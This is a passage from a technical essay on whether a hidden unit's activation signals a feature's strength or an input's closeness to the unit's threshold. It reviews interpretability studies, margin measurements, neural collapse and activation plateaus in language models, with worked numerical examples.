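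Fixing activations at their average would be more informative here too. For the unit that usually outputs 5, one could replace an output of 0.2 with 5 on some inputs and an output of 9.8 with 5 on others. Both replacements change the activation by 4.8 and remove the evidence that the input was unusual. One could repeat this across many units, also matching the changes for the outgoing weights. Consistently more errors from replacing the low values would favour the distance reading, while consistently more from replacing the high values would favour the strength reading.

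## What units respond to across their whole range

Removing or changing activations shows which ones a network needs, but not what they mean. To learn that, researchers have to see where inputs known to contain a feature fall in a unit's range. The strength reading predicts that they fall at the top, while Oursland's reading predicts that they fall near the threshold.

### Looking only at the top

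Most interpretability methods can't settle this question because they only examine the inputs that excite a unit most. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) call these inputs maximally exciting images and find that nearly every tool for studying vision models relies on them. The simplest tool runs many images through the network and shows a person the few that activate the unit most. Activation maximization constructs such an image instead. Heatmaps mark the part of an image that contributes most to the activation.

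Automated versions also look at only the highest activations. Network Dissection, a widely used method, starts with images in which people have outlined objects and materials. It takes the positions where a unit's activation is in its top 0.5% and picks the concept whose outlines overlap with them most. The overlap score is the number of positions that the top activations and the concept share, divided by the number that either covers. If the top activations cover 40 positions, the concept covers 60 and they share 20, the score is 20/80 = 0.25. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, allowed logical combinations of concepts, such as "car OR bus", which can describe a unit that responds to several things.

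With a cutoff of 0.5%, these methods use only the strongest 50 of every 10,000 activations. The assumption is that the other 9,950 are either weaker signs of the same thing or not worth explaining. A unit that gives about 10 for dogs and about 5 for cats would look like a pure dog detector.

The selected examples may not even represent the top of a unit's range well. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that a fixed cutoff tends to select examples that only just pass it. If a unit's activations follow a bell curve, for instance, 28% of those more than 3 standard deviations above the mean are less than 3.1 standard deviations above it. A slightly different cutoff can therefore change many of the examples and the unit's apparent meaning. Activation maximization has the opposite problem, because it can produce an extreme image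 unlike anything the network normally receives.

### Strong activations are more specific

The best-known evidence for trusting large activations comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. The researchers chose four features with straightforward interpretations: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure.

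For each feature, the researchers took roughly 1,000 pieces of text that activated it and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well the feature's description fitted each one. A 3 meant that the feature cleanly identified the text, a 2 that it was only loosely related to the text or was related to something nearby, a 1 that the connection was vague or distant, and a 0 that it was irrelevant. They also checked some of the grades by hand.

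Inputs that strongly activated a feature all fitted its description well, and the fit worsened as activation fell. The inputs that most strongly activated the bridge feature were essentially all references to the bridge, while weaker activations included similar bridges and other tourist attractions. Weakly activating inputs were often still related to the feature's theme. For example, the transit feature was weakly active on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

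Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations. Activation might measure the model's confidence that a concept is present, which is the strength reading. It might also measure how central an example is to the concept, so that the Golden Gate Bridge scores higher than other San Francisco landmarks. A large activation would then mean that the input is close to a typical example, much as in a tuned neuron. The other explanations are less relevant to this question. The autoencoder may separate features imperfectly, other features may interfere, or the descriptions may contain slight errors that show up mainly at low activations.

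When they also fixed the bridge feature at ten times its maximum, the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed a feature for errors in code at three times its maximum, the model reported an error in code that had none. If a large value meant that the input was far from these concepts, raising the value should have moved the model away from them.

This is good evidence for the strength reading of these features, but the autoencoder's design favours that reading. To rebuild the model's activations, it multiplies each feature's activation by a fixed direction and adds up the results, so a larger activation adds more of that direction. Training also penalises the size of the activations. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, so even in the smallest autoencoder, with about a million features, more than 99.97% were at zero. If a feature's being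 at zero meant that the token belonged to its concept, every token would belong to about a million concepts.

Ordinary units, which have neither this penalty nor this rule for rebuilding, behave differently. For 82% of the features they sampled, Templeton and colleagues found no unit in the earlier layers whose correlation with the feature was above 0.3. Randomly chosen units also had significantly less specific activations than random features. The four carefully chosen features are therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary hidden unit's large activations mean.

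Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, give a geometric reason to distrust small activations. A feature's pre-activation can be written as

z = ‖w‖ · ‖x‖ · cos θ + b,

where θ is the angle between the input x and the feature's weights w. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. With ‖w‖ = 1, ‖x‖ = 10 and b = −2, a cosine of 0.5 gives an activation of 3, while a cosine of 0.25 gives only 0.5. Dooms and Wilhelm plot this relationship for an autoencoder trained on GPT-2. They conclude that a feature with a small activation has probably not detected anything, and recommend a minimum activation when evaluating features.

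The correlation is real, but, as they note, it follows from how the encoder computes its activations. It would hold even for random weights, so it can't show whether the feature lies in the direction of the weights, as it does on the strength reading, or on the threshold, as Oursland assumes. The cosine also doesn't determine the activation by itself. For the unit with weights (3, 4) and a bias of −10, the inputs (2, 1) and (4, 2) have the same cosine with the weights, about 0.89, but the first gives an activation of 0 and the second gives 10.

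### Meanings that change along the range

A unit's strongest activations can be specific and still give an incomplete picture. Zhou and colleagues give an example from DINOv3, a vision model. They used a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to find features, and an image generator to produce pictures at different activation levels. The generator favours images in proportion to

p(x) · e^(β·s(x)),

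where p(x) is how likely the image x is without any steering, s(x) is the feature's activation and β sets how hard to push. With β = 0.5, for instance, an image with an activation of 12 becomes e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely relative to an equally natural one with an activation of 10.

At lower activations, one feature's images showed green, court-like surfaces and line markings, often without a clear ball. At higher activations, they consistently showed a tennis ball, even when the surroundings varied. Zhou and colleagues conclude that looking only at extreme activations can overemphasize one part of what a feature responds to.

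This is only one example, and the pictures depend partly on the generator. When Zhou and colleagues used a generator trained only on faces, the average quality of the explanations for other features fell. The example also fits the strength reading, since a tennis-ball detector could respond weakly to courts because balls are often found there. It gives us reason to look below the maximum, but not to think that the main meaning lies at zero.

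La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, examined much more of the range. They sorted a unit's non-zero activations into five clusters, from lowest to highest, and identified the logical formula that best matched each cluster. They found that lowering the usual cutoff favoured some categories of concept over others, and that starting from the lowest activations changed the results again. Their preliminary experiments also suggested that the network uses several ranges of activation to make decisions.

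They don't claim that every range has a clear meaning, and they describe some activations as "unspecialized". They also warn that longer formulas can artificially raise the overlap score, so they measure the match in both directions. In the earlier example, half of the 40 activations in the range fall on the concept, but these 20 cover only a third of the concept's 60 positions.

The clusters leave out zeros, which excludes every input at or below a ReLU unit's threshold. This is an important limitation for testing the distance reading. The method can show that intermediate activations have their own meanings, but it can't test what closeness to the threshold means for inputs below it.

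In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for language models, including GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B. They recorded activations for labelled texts, such as news stories labelled by topic and film reviews labelled positive or negative. In GPT-2, the 30% of units most strongly active for positive reviews and the 30% most strongly active for negative ones overlapped by more than 60%, compared with about 30% for two random selections of that size.

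A unit's values for each label usually formed a rough bell curve. Across five datasets, between 91% and almost 100% of Llama's units passed a lenient test for this shape. In the units most relevant to a label, the curves had different averages and limited overlap, while in less relevant units they overlapped heavily.

Haider and colleagues associate one Llama unit with science and technology. Stories that produced activations near the average for that label were about microprocessors. Stories near the top of the label's range mixed in business topics such as subscription plans, and those near the bottom mixed in sport and world affairs. For a second unit, business stories fell in the middle of the range, with technology above them and world affairs below.

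Whether a bell curve in the middle of the range contradicts the strength reading depends on what lies above it. Suppose that label A's activations average 1 and label B's average 3, that both have a standard deviation of 1, and that there are equally many texts with each label. The table shows the probability that a text has label B, first with only these two labels and then with a third, C, whose activations average 5.

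| Activation | Probability of B, with A only | Probability of B, with A and C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.12 |

With two labels, the largest activations are the strongest evidence for B, although a typical B text activates the unit at only 3. With three labels, mid-range activations are the strongest evidence for B and the largest are evidence for C, so someone who read only the top examples would miss B.

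The middle case partly resembles the distance reading, because an activation close to 3 indicates B. A later Abs unit that subtracted 3 from the activation would output small values for texts labelled B. But the first unit's zero has no special role, and the B texts are three standard deviations from it.

Haider and colleagues then intervened on these ranges. For each label, they took the average activation plus or minus a chosen number of standard deviations, and changed a unit only when its value fell inside that range. This reduced unintended damage to other labels by up to 25 percentage points compared with masking the whole unit, or 14 for Llama. Part of that gain is expected, because changing fewer values should cause less damage whatever the values mean. The result is evidence that the ranges are meaningful only because the narrower intervention still suppressed the intended label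 effectively.

These "neurons" are also components of the hidden state, where a value near zero needn't be near any unit's threshold. The study is therefore useful for judging whether a unit's strongest activations show everything it responds to, but much less so for judging Oursland's claim about closeness.

### What lies near zero

Hamblin and colleagues come closer to that claim, because they studied how an image ends up with a pre-activation near zero. They examined a curve detector in InceptionV1, an image classifier. They multiplied each activation in the layer below by the rate at which it changes the detector's pre-activation, then added up the positive contributions (excitation) and negative contributions (inhibition) separately.

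Here are four kinds of image patch with invented numbers:

| Patch | Excitation | Inhibition | Pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve at the preferred orientation | 8 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Curve at the opposing orientation | 0.5 | 8 | −7.5 |
| Plain colour | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Both curves | 8 | 8.1 | −0.1 |

The plain patch and the patch with both curves are equally close to the threshold, but the plain patch contains nothing relevant to the detector, while the other contains strong evidence both for and against the feature. Hamblin and colleagues found real patches of both kinds. They call an image "maximally tense" if its excitation and inhibition are both strong.

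They argue that tense images explain what negative weights are for. A banana detector might respond to a duck's curved yellow bill unless something in the picture inhibits it. The inhibition lowers the pre-activation to about zero, so the unit stays off. On this account, an image near the threshold may be one that the unit must not fire for because it falls outside the unit's category.

A supporter of the distance reading can partly answer this by pointing out that, as in the Mahalanobis example, it takes several units near zero to pick out a prototype. Plain patches and pairs of curves could then both lie near one unit's threshold but produce different values in other units. This keeps the geometric account viable, but it also means that a near-zero value from one unit is weak evidence about what the image contains.

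The tension may also be unrelated to the feature. Networks can represent more features than they have units through superposition, in which features share units, but the sharing causes interference. Hamblin and colleagues demonstrated this interference in small networks trained to compute the absolute values of six inputs. Twelve hidden ReLU units can do this exactly, two for each input. With fewer units, an input that was irrelevant to an output often excited and inhibited it at the same time. In the deeper layers of InceptionV1, the same pictures strongly excited and inhibited many features, and some pictures were among the 100 most extreme for at least 15 of the 20 features sampled.

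They also tested whether people could interpret the bottom of the range. They showed 48 participants six images that strongly excited a feature, followed by nine new images. One also strongly excited the feature, one had the lowest pre-activation of all, and the other seven fell in between. People identified the strongly exciting image well in all three layers tested. They found the lowest one significantly more easily in the first layer, where it often looked like the exciting images with the colours reversed, than in the two later layers. A large negative pre-activation therefore doesn't seem to have a meaning that people can easily infer from strongly exciting images, at least in later layers.

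The images that activate a feature least contain some information, though. In a common test of interpretability, people see images that strongly activate a feature and images that activate it least, and then choose which of two new images also activates it strongly. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) suspected that people could do this by elimination. If all the least activating images show corn, for example, a person can reject a new picture of corn without knowing what the feature detects.

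As a control, they replaced the strongly activating images with images ranked 25,000th out of 50,000 and kept the least activating ones. People should then have done no better than guessing.

| Model | Participants | Trials | Correct (%) | 95% confidence interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62 | 2,480 | 60.0 | 58.1–62.0 |
| ViT-B/32 | 46 | 1,840 | 53.6 | 51.3–55.9 |

Both results are above the 50% expected from guessing, and Colin and colleagues attribute the difference to elimination. This is a good reason to correct earlier interpretability scores. ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80% in the original test, but ViT-B/32 ranks higher once each score is compared with its own baseline.

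The participants used the least activating images to decide what the unit did not respond to. If anything, low activation indicated that a feature was absent, so the result doesn't show that it signals a feature's presence. The least activating images are also not the same as those near the threshold. If a researcher ranks images by pre-activation, the lowest ones are furthest below the threshold.

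The middle-ranked images could be more relevant. If a unit's pre-activations are centred on zero, as batch normalization tends to make them, the image at rank 25,000 lies close to the threshold. Colin and colleagues assumed that such images carry little or no information about the feature, but on the distance reading they might show it best. We can't tell from the experiment which view is right, because every trial also included the least activating images. One could repeat it with only middle-ranked images as references and ask people to pick another middle-ranked image from among high-ranked and low-ranked ones.

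### A direct test

One could test whether near-zero activations indicate class membership by sorting labelled images by a unit's pre-activation and checking which classes appear where. With MNIST's 60,000 training images, a window of 3,000 images could slide from the lowest pre-activation to the highest. At each position, one would record the percentage of images in the window that show its most common digit. This would be about 10% if the unit carried no information about digits.

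This share should peak at the top of the range if strength of firing matters, and where the pre-activation is zero if distance from the threshold matters. If it peaks at several places with no preference for zero, the unit responds to particular ranges of pre-activation. Comparing the window at zero with the others is essential, since a digit might fill the band around zero only because its images happen to lie between those of two other digits.

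The same measurement would help with the problem of negation. An Abs unit with small outputs for 3s and large outputs for 8s could be measuring distance from 3s or detecting 8s. Distance from 3s is the better description if nearly all the images with outputs near zero are 3s and those with large outputs are a mixture of many digits. Detecting 8s is the better description if the images with outputs near zero are a mixture and nearly all those with large outputs are 8s. One would also need to check that most 3s produce outputs near zero, and to repeat the measurement on test images and on an untrained network.

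Sorting inputs by activation shows which ones produce a small activation, but not whether the network uses it. This is easy to check in Oursland's networks, because their single hidden layer feeds straight into the logits. If the network uses a unit's near-zero activation to identify 3s, lowering that activation should raise the logit for 3 relative to the others. The last layer's weights show whether it does.

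None of the experiments above amounts to this test. Templeton and colleagues graded only active features, La Rosa and colleagues left out zeros, and Haider and colleagues studied values that have no threshold at zero. Oursland changed activations or constrained the outputs, but didn't sort images by their distance from each threshold. His 20 ReLU and 20 Abs networks and the MNIST labels would be enough to run the test.

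## Where inputs lie relative to the classifier's decision boundary

Researchers have measured how far inputs lie from the classifier's decision boundary, where two classes tie for the largest logit, much more thoroughly than how far they lie from unit thresholds. Oursland's claim about features near the boundary concerns unit thresholds, so these measurements are only indirect evidence about it. They can still show whether trained classifiers treat inputs as near prototypes or far from them.

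### Measuring the margin

An input's margin is the length of the smallest change that gives it a different prediction. This length depends on which directions of change are allowed. Suppose the largest logit exceeds the second largest by g = 4x₁ + 0.1x₂, and g = 2 for some input. To make the two logits equal by changing only one coordinate, we would have to decrease x₁ by 0.5 or x₂ by 20.

If the boundary is flat and S is the set of allowed directions, the margin is |g| / ‖w_S‖, where w_S is the part of g's weights that lies in S. The boundary of a deep network bends, so this formula is only approximate. DeepFool, a standard method, applies the formula repeatedly, each time moving the input to where the boundary would be if it were flat, until the prediction changes. Because the change it finds alters the prediction, DeepFool can overestimate the margin but not underestimate it.

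In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) restricted DeepFool to chosen directions. They began with 10,000 artificial points, each with 100 coordinates. A gap of 5 separated the two classes in one known direction, and the other 99 directions contained only random noise with a standard deviation of 1. (The paper's formula implies a gap of 10, but its results fit 5.) A network with ten hidden layers of 500 units learned to classify every test point correctly. The table gives the margins of 1,000 points.

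| Allowed directions | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The useful direction | 1.74 | 2.50 | 3.22 |
| All 99 noise directions | 4.85 | 12.36 | 31.60 |
| Three fixed noise directions | 30.68 | 102.0 | 229.5 |
| Three fixed random directions | 17.21 | 27.90 | 80.61 |

In the useful direction, the boundary lies halfway across the gap. In three fixed noise directions, a typical point has to move about 100 standard deviations to change class, so these directions barely affect the network's decision. The network isn't completely invariant to noise, however, because when DeepFool could combine all 99 noise directions, the median margin was 12.36, not much more than the noise's typical length of about 10.

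### Margins in real images

We don't know in advance which directions in photographs are useful, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues divided images into frequencies, from smooth shading (low) to fine detail (high). In networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet, test images had small margins at low frequencies and large margins at high ones. On CIFAR-10, the margins were more even across frequencies.

This pattern could have come from the networks' design rather than the data. To check, researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks on the altered images. On MNIST and ImageNet, the margins roughly swapped too, although ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.1%.

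They also removed the high frequencies from CIFAR-10's training images. A network trained on the filtered images became almost invariant to fine detail and still classified 89.67% of test images correctly, compared with 93.0% for the ordinary network. The ordinary network classified only 27.45% of the filtered images correctly, so it must have been using that detail. Together, these experiments are good evidence that the boundary is close to the data in the directions the network uses to separate the classes.

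This is compatible with both the strength and distance readings. Changing an input in a direction perpendicular to a first-layer unit's weights does not affect that unit's activation. If the noise is perpendicular to the weights of every first-layer unit, it does not affect the classifier's output, whether later layers rely on large activations or small ones.

### Moving a few training examples

The boundary can also change a great deal when the training examples move slightly. In another artificial dataset, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues gave networks two ways to separate the classes. In one direction, the classes alternated in stripes 10 apart. In another, they were a small distance, ε, apart, and a single straight cut could separate them. When ε was below 0.2, the networks used the stripes and almost ignored the other direction. When it was above 0.5, they abruptly switched to the straight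 cut. Every network classified all the test points correctly, so the change did not show up in accuracy.

They then took a CIFAR-10 network with 90% accuracy and moved 100 of its 50,000 training images just across the decision boundary, keeping their original labels. After further training, the boundary was much farther from those 100 images in the direction of the move. It changed far less around 1,000 images they had not moved, and accuracy stayed at 90%.

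This is hard to explain if the network compares pixels with an average image for each class, because moving 0.2% of the images slightly would hardly change the averages. Prototypes could still exist in a later layer, after the network has rearranged the images.

### Neural collapse

The best evidence for such prototypes comes from the last hidden layer. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after a network already classifies practically all its training images correctly. They found four related changes, which they called neural collapse:

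- The activations for images of the same class gather at their mean.
- The class means become equally long and equally far apart, measured from the average of all the classes.
- Each class's weights in the last layer line up with its mean.
- The network's predictions come to agree with choosing the nearest class mean.

With three classes, the class means form an equilateral triangle around the overall average. In general, the cosine of the angle between any two class means, measured from the overall average, is −1/(C − 1), where C is the number of classes. For ten classes, the angle is about 96 degrees.

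Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks across three designs and seven image collections, including MNIST and ImageNet. As training went on, the share of test images that a network did not assign to the class with the nearest training mean fell towards zero. They also used DeepFool to estimate how far 100 test images per network lay from the decision boundary. These margins generally grew during this stage of training, by a median of about 2.5% of an image's length.

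Algebra shows that one can always construct prototypes for the output layer, but not that they match real class averages. Neural collapse is evidence that they do. Agreement with the nearest mean isn't separate evidence, because Papyan and colleagues prove that once the activations have collapsed into this symmetrical arrangement, the best last layer by either of two standard criteria must have matching weights and choose the class with the nearest mean.

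### Where collapse happens and where it doesn't

Papyan and colleagues trained their networks for hundreds of epochs on equal numbers of images per class, without randomly altering the images. Later work suggests that these conditions matter.

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, 2022) found that activations usually gathered at their class means for training images but not for test images. With more training images, the activations became less scattered for test images and more scattered for training images. The scatter for test images doesn't contradict the earlier result on test images, since an activation can be far from its class mean and still be closer to it than to any other class mean.

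More recent studies have found that ordinary training often stops short of full collapse. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, Rupa (2026) trained networks with cross-entropy for 600 epochs. The networks classified all the training images correctly from epoch 10, but the scatter within classes never fell below 7.6% of the scatter between class means. Rupa brought the figure below 1% in deeper ReLU networks by switching to a loss based on squared errors. Networks with three or fewer hidden layers levelled off between 3% and 8%.

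In *Neural Collapse by Design*, Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) blame the cross-entropy loss because training can reduce it by lengthening activations or weights without improving their directions. Their alternative, NONL, rescales both to length 1. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-100. "Spread of class means" is roughly the number of directions the means occupy.

| | Full collapse | Cross-entropy | NONL |
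|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of class means | 9 / 99 | 8.6 / 57.1 | 9.0 / 99.0 |
| Squared gap between activations and class weights | 0 / 0 | 0.59 / 0.83 | 0.11 / 0.01 |
| Accuracy (%) | – | 94.6 / 72.1 | 94.9 / 73.6 |

With ten classes, ordinary training brings the class means close to the expected arrangement, but with 100 they are far from it. Koromilas and colleagues also report that cross-entropy leaves much more scatter within classes, though their measure counts the directions of the scatter and not its size. The differences in accuracy are small. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) reports an even clearer case, in which networks trained with Adam collapsed and those trained with AdamW, a close variant, did not, yet their accuracy on held-out images was similar. Networks can evidently classify well without collapsing.

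Theoretical results are also mixed. According to the summary in *CÆNL* (2026), the best solutions for certain deep networks come closer to collapse as depth increases, whereas in shallow ReLU networks, whether the best solutions collapse depends on the data. *Unpacking Softmax* (2025) notes that when class sizes are unequal, several rare classes can collapse to the same point. A nearest-mean rule can't tell those classes apart.

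Oursland's networks are unlikely to have reached full neural collapse, because they have a single hidden layer and were trained with cross-entropy. The ReLU versions also fell short of the 99.9% training accuracy on MNIST that Papyan and colleagues used to mark the start of the phase in which they studied collapse.

### Which layer, and which units?

Collapse is strongest in the last hidden layer. Hui and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on 1,000 MNIST images, and the first layer collapsed least. In *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, Parker, Onal and Stengel (2023) found some collapse in most hidden layers, generally increasing with depth. They also found that the shallower layers accounted for most of the reduction in scatter within classes. The two results are compatible because an early layer can remove a lot of scatter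 and still leave more than later layers do.

This supports interpreting the classifier's final decision in terms of distance, but class prototypes don't determine what any one unit's activation means. For example, two fully collapsed networks could each have three classes and three ReLU units in the last hidden layer.

| Image | Activations, network 1 | Activations, network 2 | Logits for A, B and C in both |
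|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 2 | 4, −2, −2 |
| B | 0, 2, 0 | 2, 0, 2 | −2, 4, −2 |
| C | 0, 0, 2 | 2, 2, 0 | −2, −2, 4 |

In network 1, each class has a unit that is on only for that class, with a weight of 2 to its logit and −1 to the others. In network 2, each class has a unit that is off only for that class, with a weight of −2 to its logit and 1 to the others. Both networks have all four properties of neural collapse and produce the same logits, but network 1 identifies a class by a large activation and network 2 by a zero.

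The usual measures of collapse can't distinguish these networks because they depend on lengths, angles and distances. Rotating or reflecting all the activations and weights together preserves these quantities, but it can change whether a particular unit's activation is high or low for a class.

One theoretical result does favour network 1. Koromilas and colleagues cite a proof by Kini and colleagues that, for supervised contrastive learning with ReLU activations, the best arrangement has class means at right angles. ReLU activations can't be negative, so two class means can be at right angles only if no unit is on for both. Each unit would therefore be on for at most one class, which fits the strength reading. However, supervised contrastive learning trains a network to bring images of the same class together, and the result doesn't automatically carry over to networks trained with cross-entropy.

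### Activation plateaus in GPT-2

Language models also seem to respond similarly to nearby activations. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim (2024) tested this by giving GPT-2 ten-token sequences and changing the last token's hidden state after the first of 12 layers. He measured how far the next-token probabilities moved from the original ones using KL divergence, which is zero if the two sets are identical.

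He rotated the hidden state in random directions while keeping its length fixed. When he started from a real hidden state, the output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, then changed quickly. That rotation moves the end of the vector by 68% of its length, so the region where the output barely changes is wide. When he started from artificial hidden states with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the output began to change immediately.

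Heimersheim also found that moving towards another real hidden state ended the plateau sooner than moving in a random direction. He later became less confident in this result because further work suggested that the choice of random directions could explain much of the difference.

Heimersheim had expected plateaus because a model needs some way to suppress the interference that superposition causes. In the comments, Lawrence objected that any model that works well should give similar outputs for similar inputs, with or without superposition. Heimersheim agreed that the experiment couldn't test for superposition, but replied that a model still needs some mechanism to behave that way. The difference between real and artificial states disappeared when he made the change at the twelfth layer instead, which suggests that the layers in between absorb small changes.

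One suggested mechanism is the ReLU threshold, which blocks disturbances too small to turn a unit on. This would work best if hidden states lay far from the thresholds of inactive units. That fits poorly with the idea that the informative inputs are close to thresholds, but the experiment didn't measure where the thresholds were.

### Stable regions in larger models

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, followed this up in the OLMo and Qwen2 model families, with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. They took the last token's hidden states from two texts, A and B, and replaced A's state with a mixture,

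A + α(B − A),

at 50 values of α from 0 to 1. They then measured how far the final hidden state moved.

For pairs such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in", the final state hardly changed at first, then jumped, then levelled off. Janiak and colleagues interpret the flat parts as two stable regions with a boundary between them. For pairs with similar endings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the final state changed at a nearly steady rate.

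They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from books. The jumps became sharper with model size and training, and models with random weights showed almost none. The pattern also appeared in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

Janiak and colleagues' examples support a narrower claim than their suggestion that the regions correspond to differences in meaning. In Qwen2-0.5B, the pairs of passages with the most gradual changes ended in the same token, often just "the" or a comma, even when they had nothing else in common. After only one layer, the last token's hidden state may mostly represent the token itself.

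They also counted how many units crossed their thresholds, changing sign, between the two ends of the path. In the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of the 4,864 gate units did, although the output usually jumped only once. One boundary in the model's behaviour can therefore involve many unit thresholds. But the count compares only the two ends, so it doesn't show where along the path the units switched. If they switched throughout, most threshold crossings make little difference to the output, but if they switched together at the jump, the thresholds are concentrated at the boundary, as Balestriero and colleagues found late in training on MNIST. Counting the sign changes at each of the 50 steps would show which happened.

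### The same boundary from different units

Hui and colleagues point out that networks with identical decision boundaries can differ in whether they collapse. They can also differ in how their units encode the classes. Suppose typical inputs of class A lie at x = 5 and those of class B at x = −5. Network 1 uses ReLU(x) for A and ReLU(−x) for B, and predicts the class with the larger output. Network 2 uses ReLU(5 − x) for A and ReLU(x + 5) for B, and predicts the class with the smaller output.

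| Input x | Network 1, units for A and B | Network 2, units for A and B | Prediction of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0, 5 | 10, 0 | B |
| −1 | 0, 1 | 6, 4 | B |
| 0 | 0, 0 | 5, 5 | tie |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 4, 6 | A |
| 5 | 5, 0 | 0, 10 | A |

The decision boundary is at zero in both networks, so typical inputs have a margin of 5 in each. In network 1, a typical A is 5 away from the threshold of the unit for A, which outputs 5. In network 2, the same input lies exactly on the threshold of the unit for A, which outputs zero. An input must move the same distance in both networks before the prediction changes, so we can distinguish the networks only by their units' pre-activations and outgoing weights.
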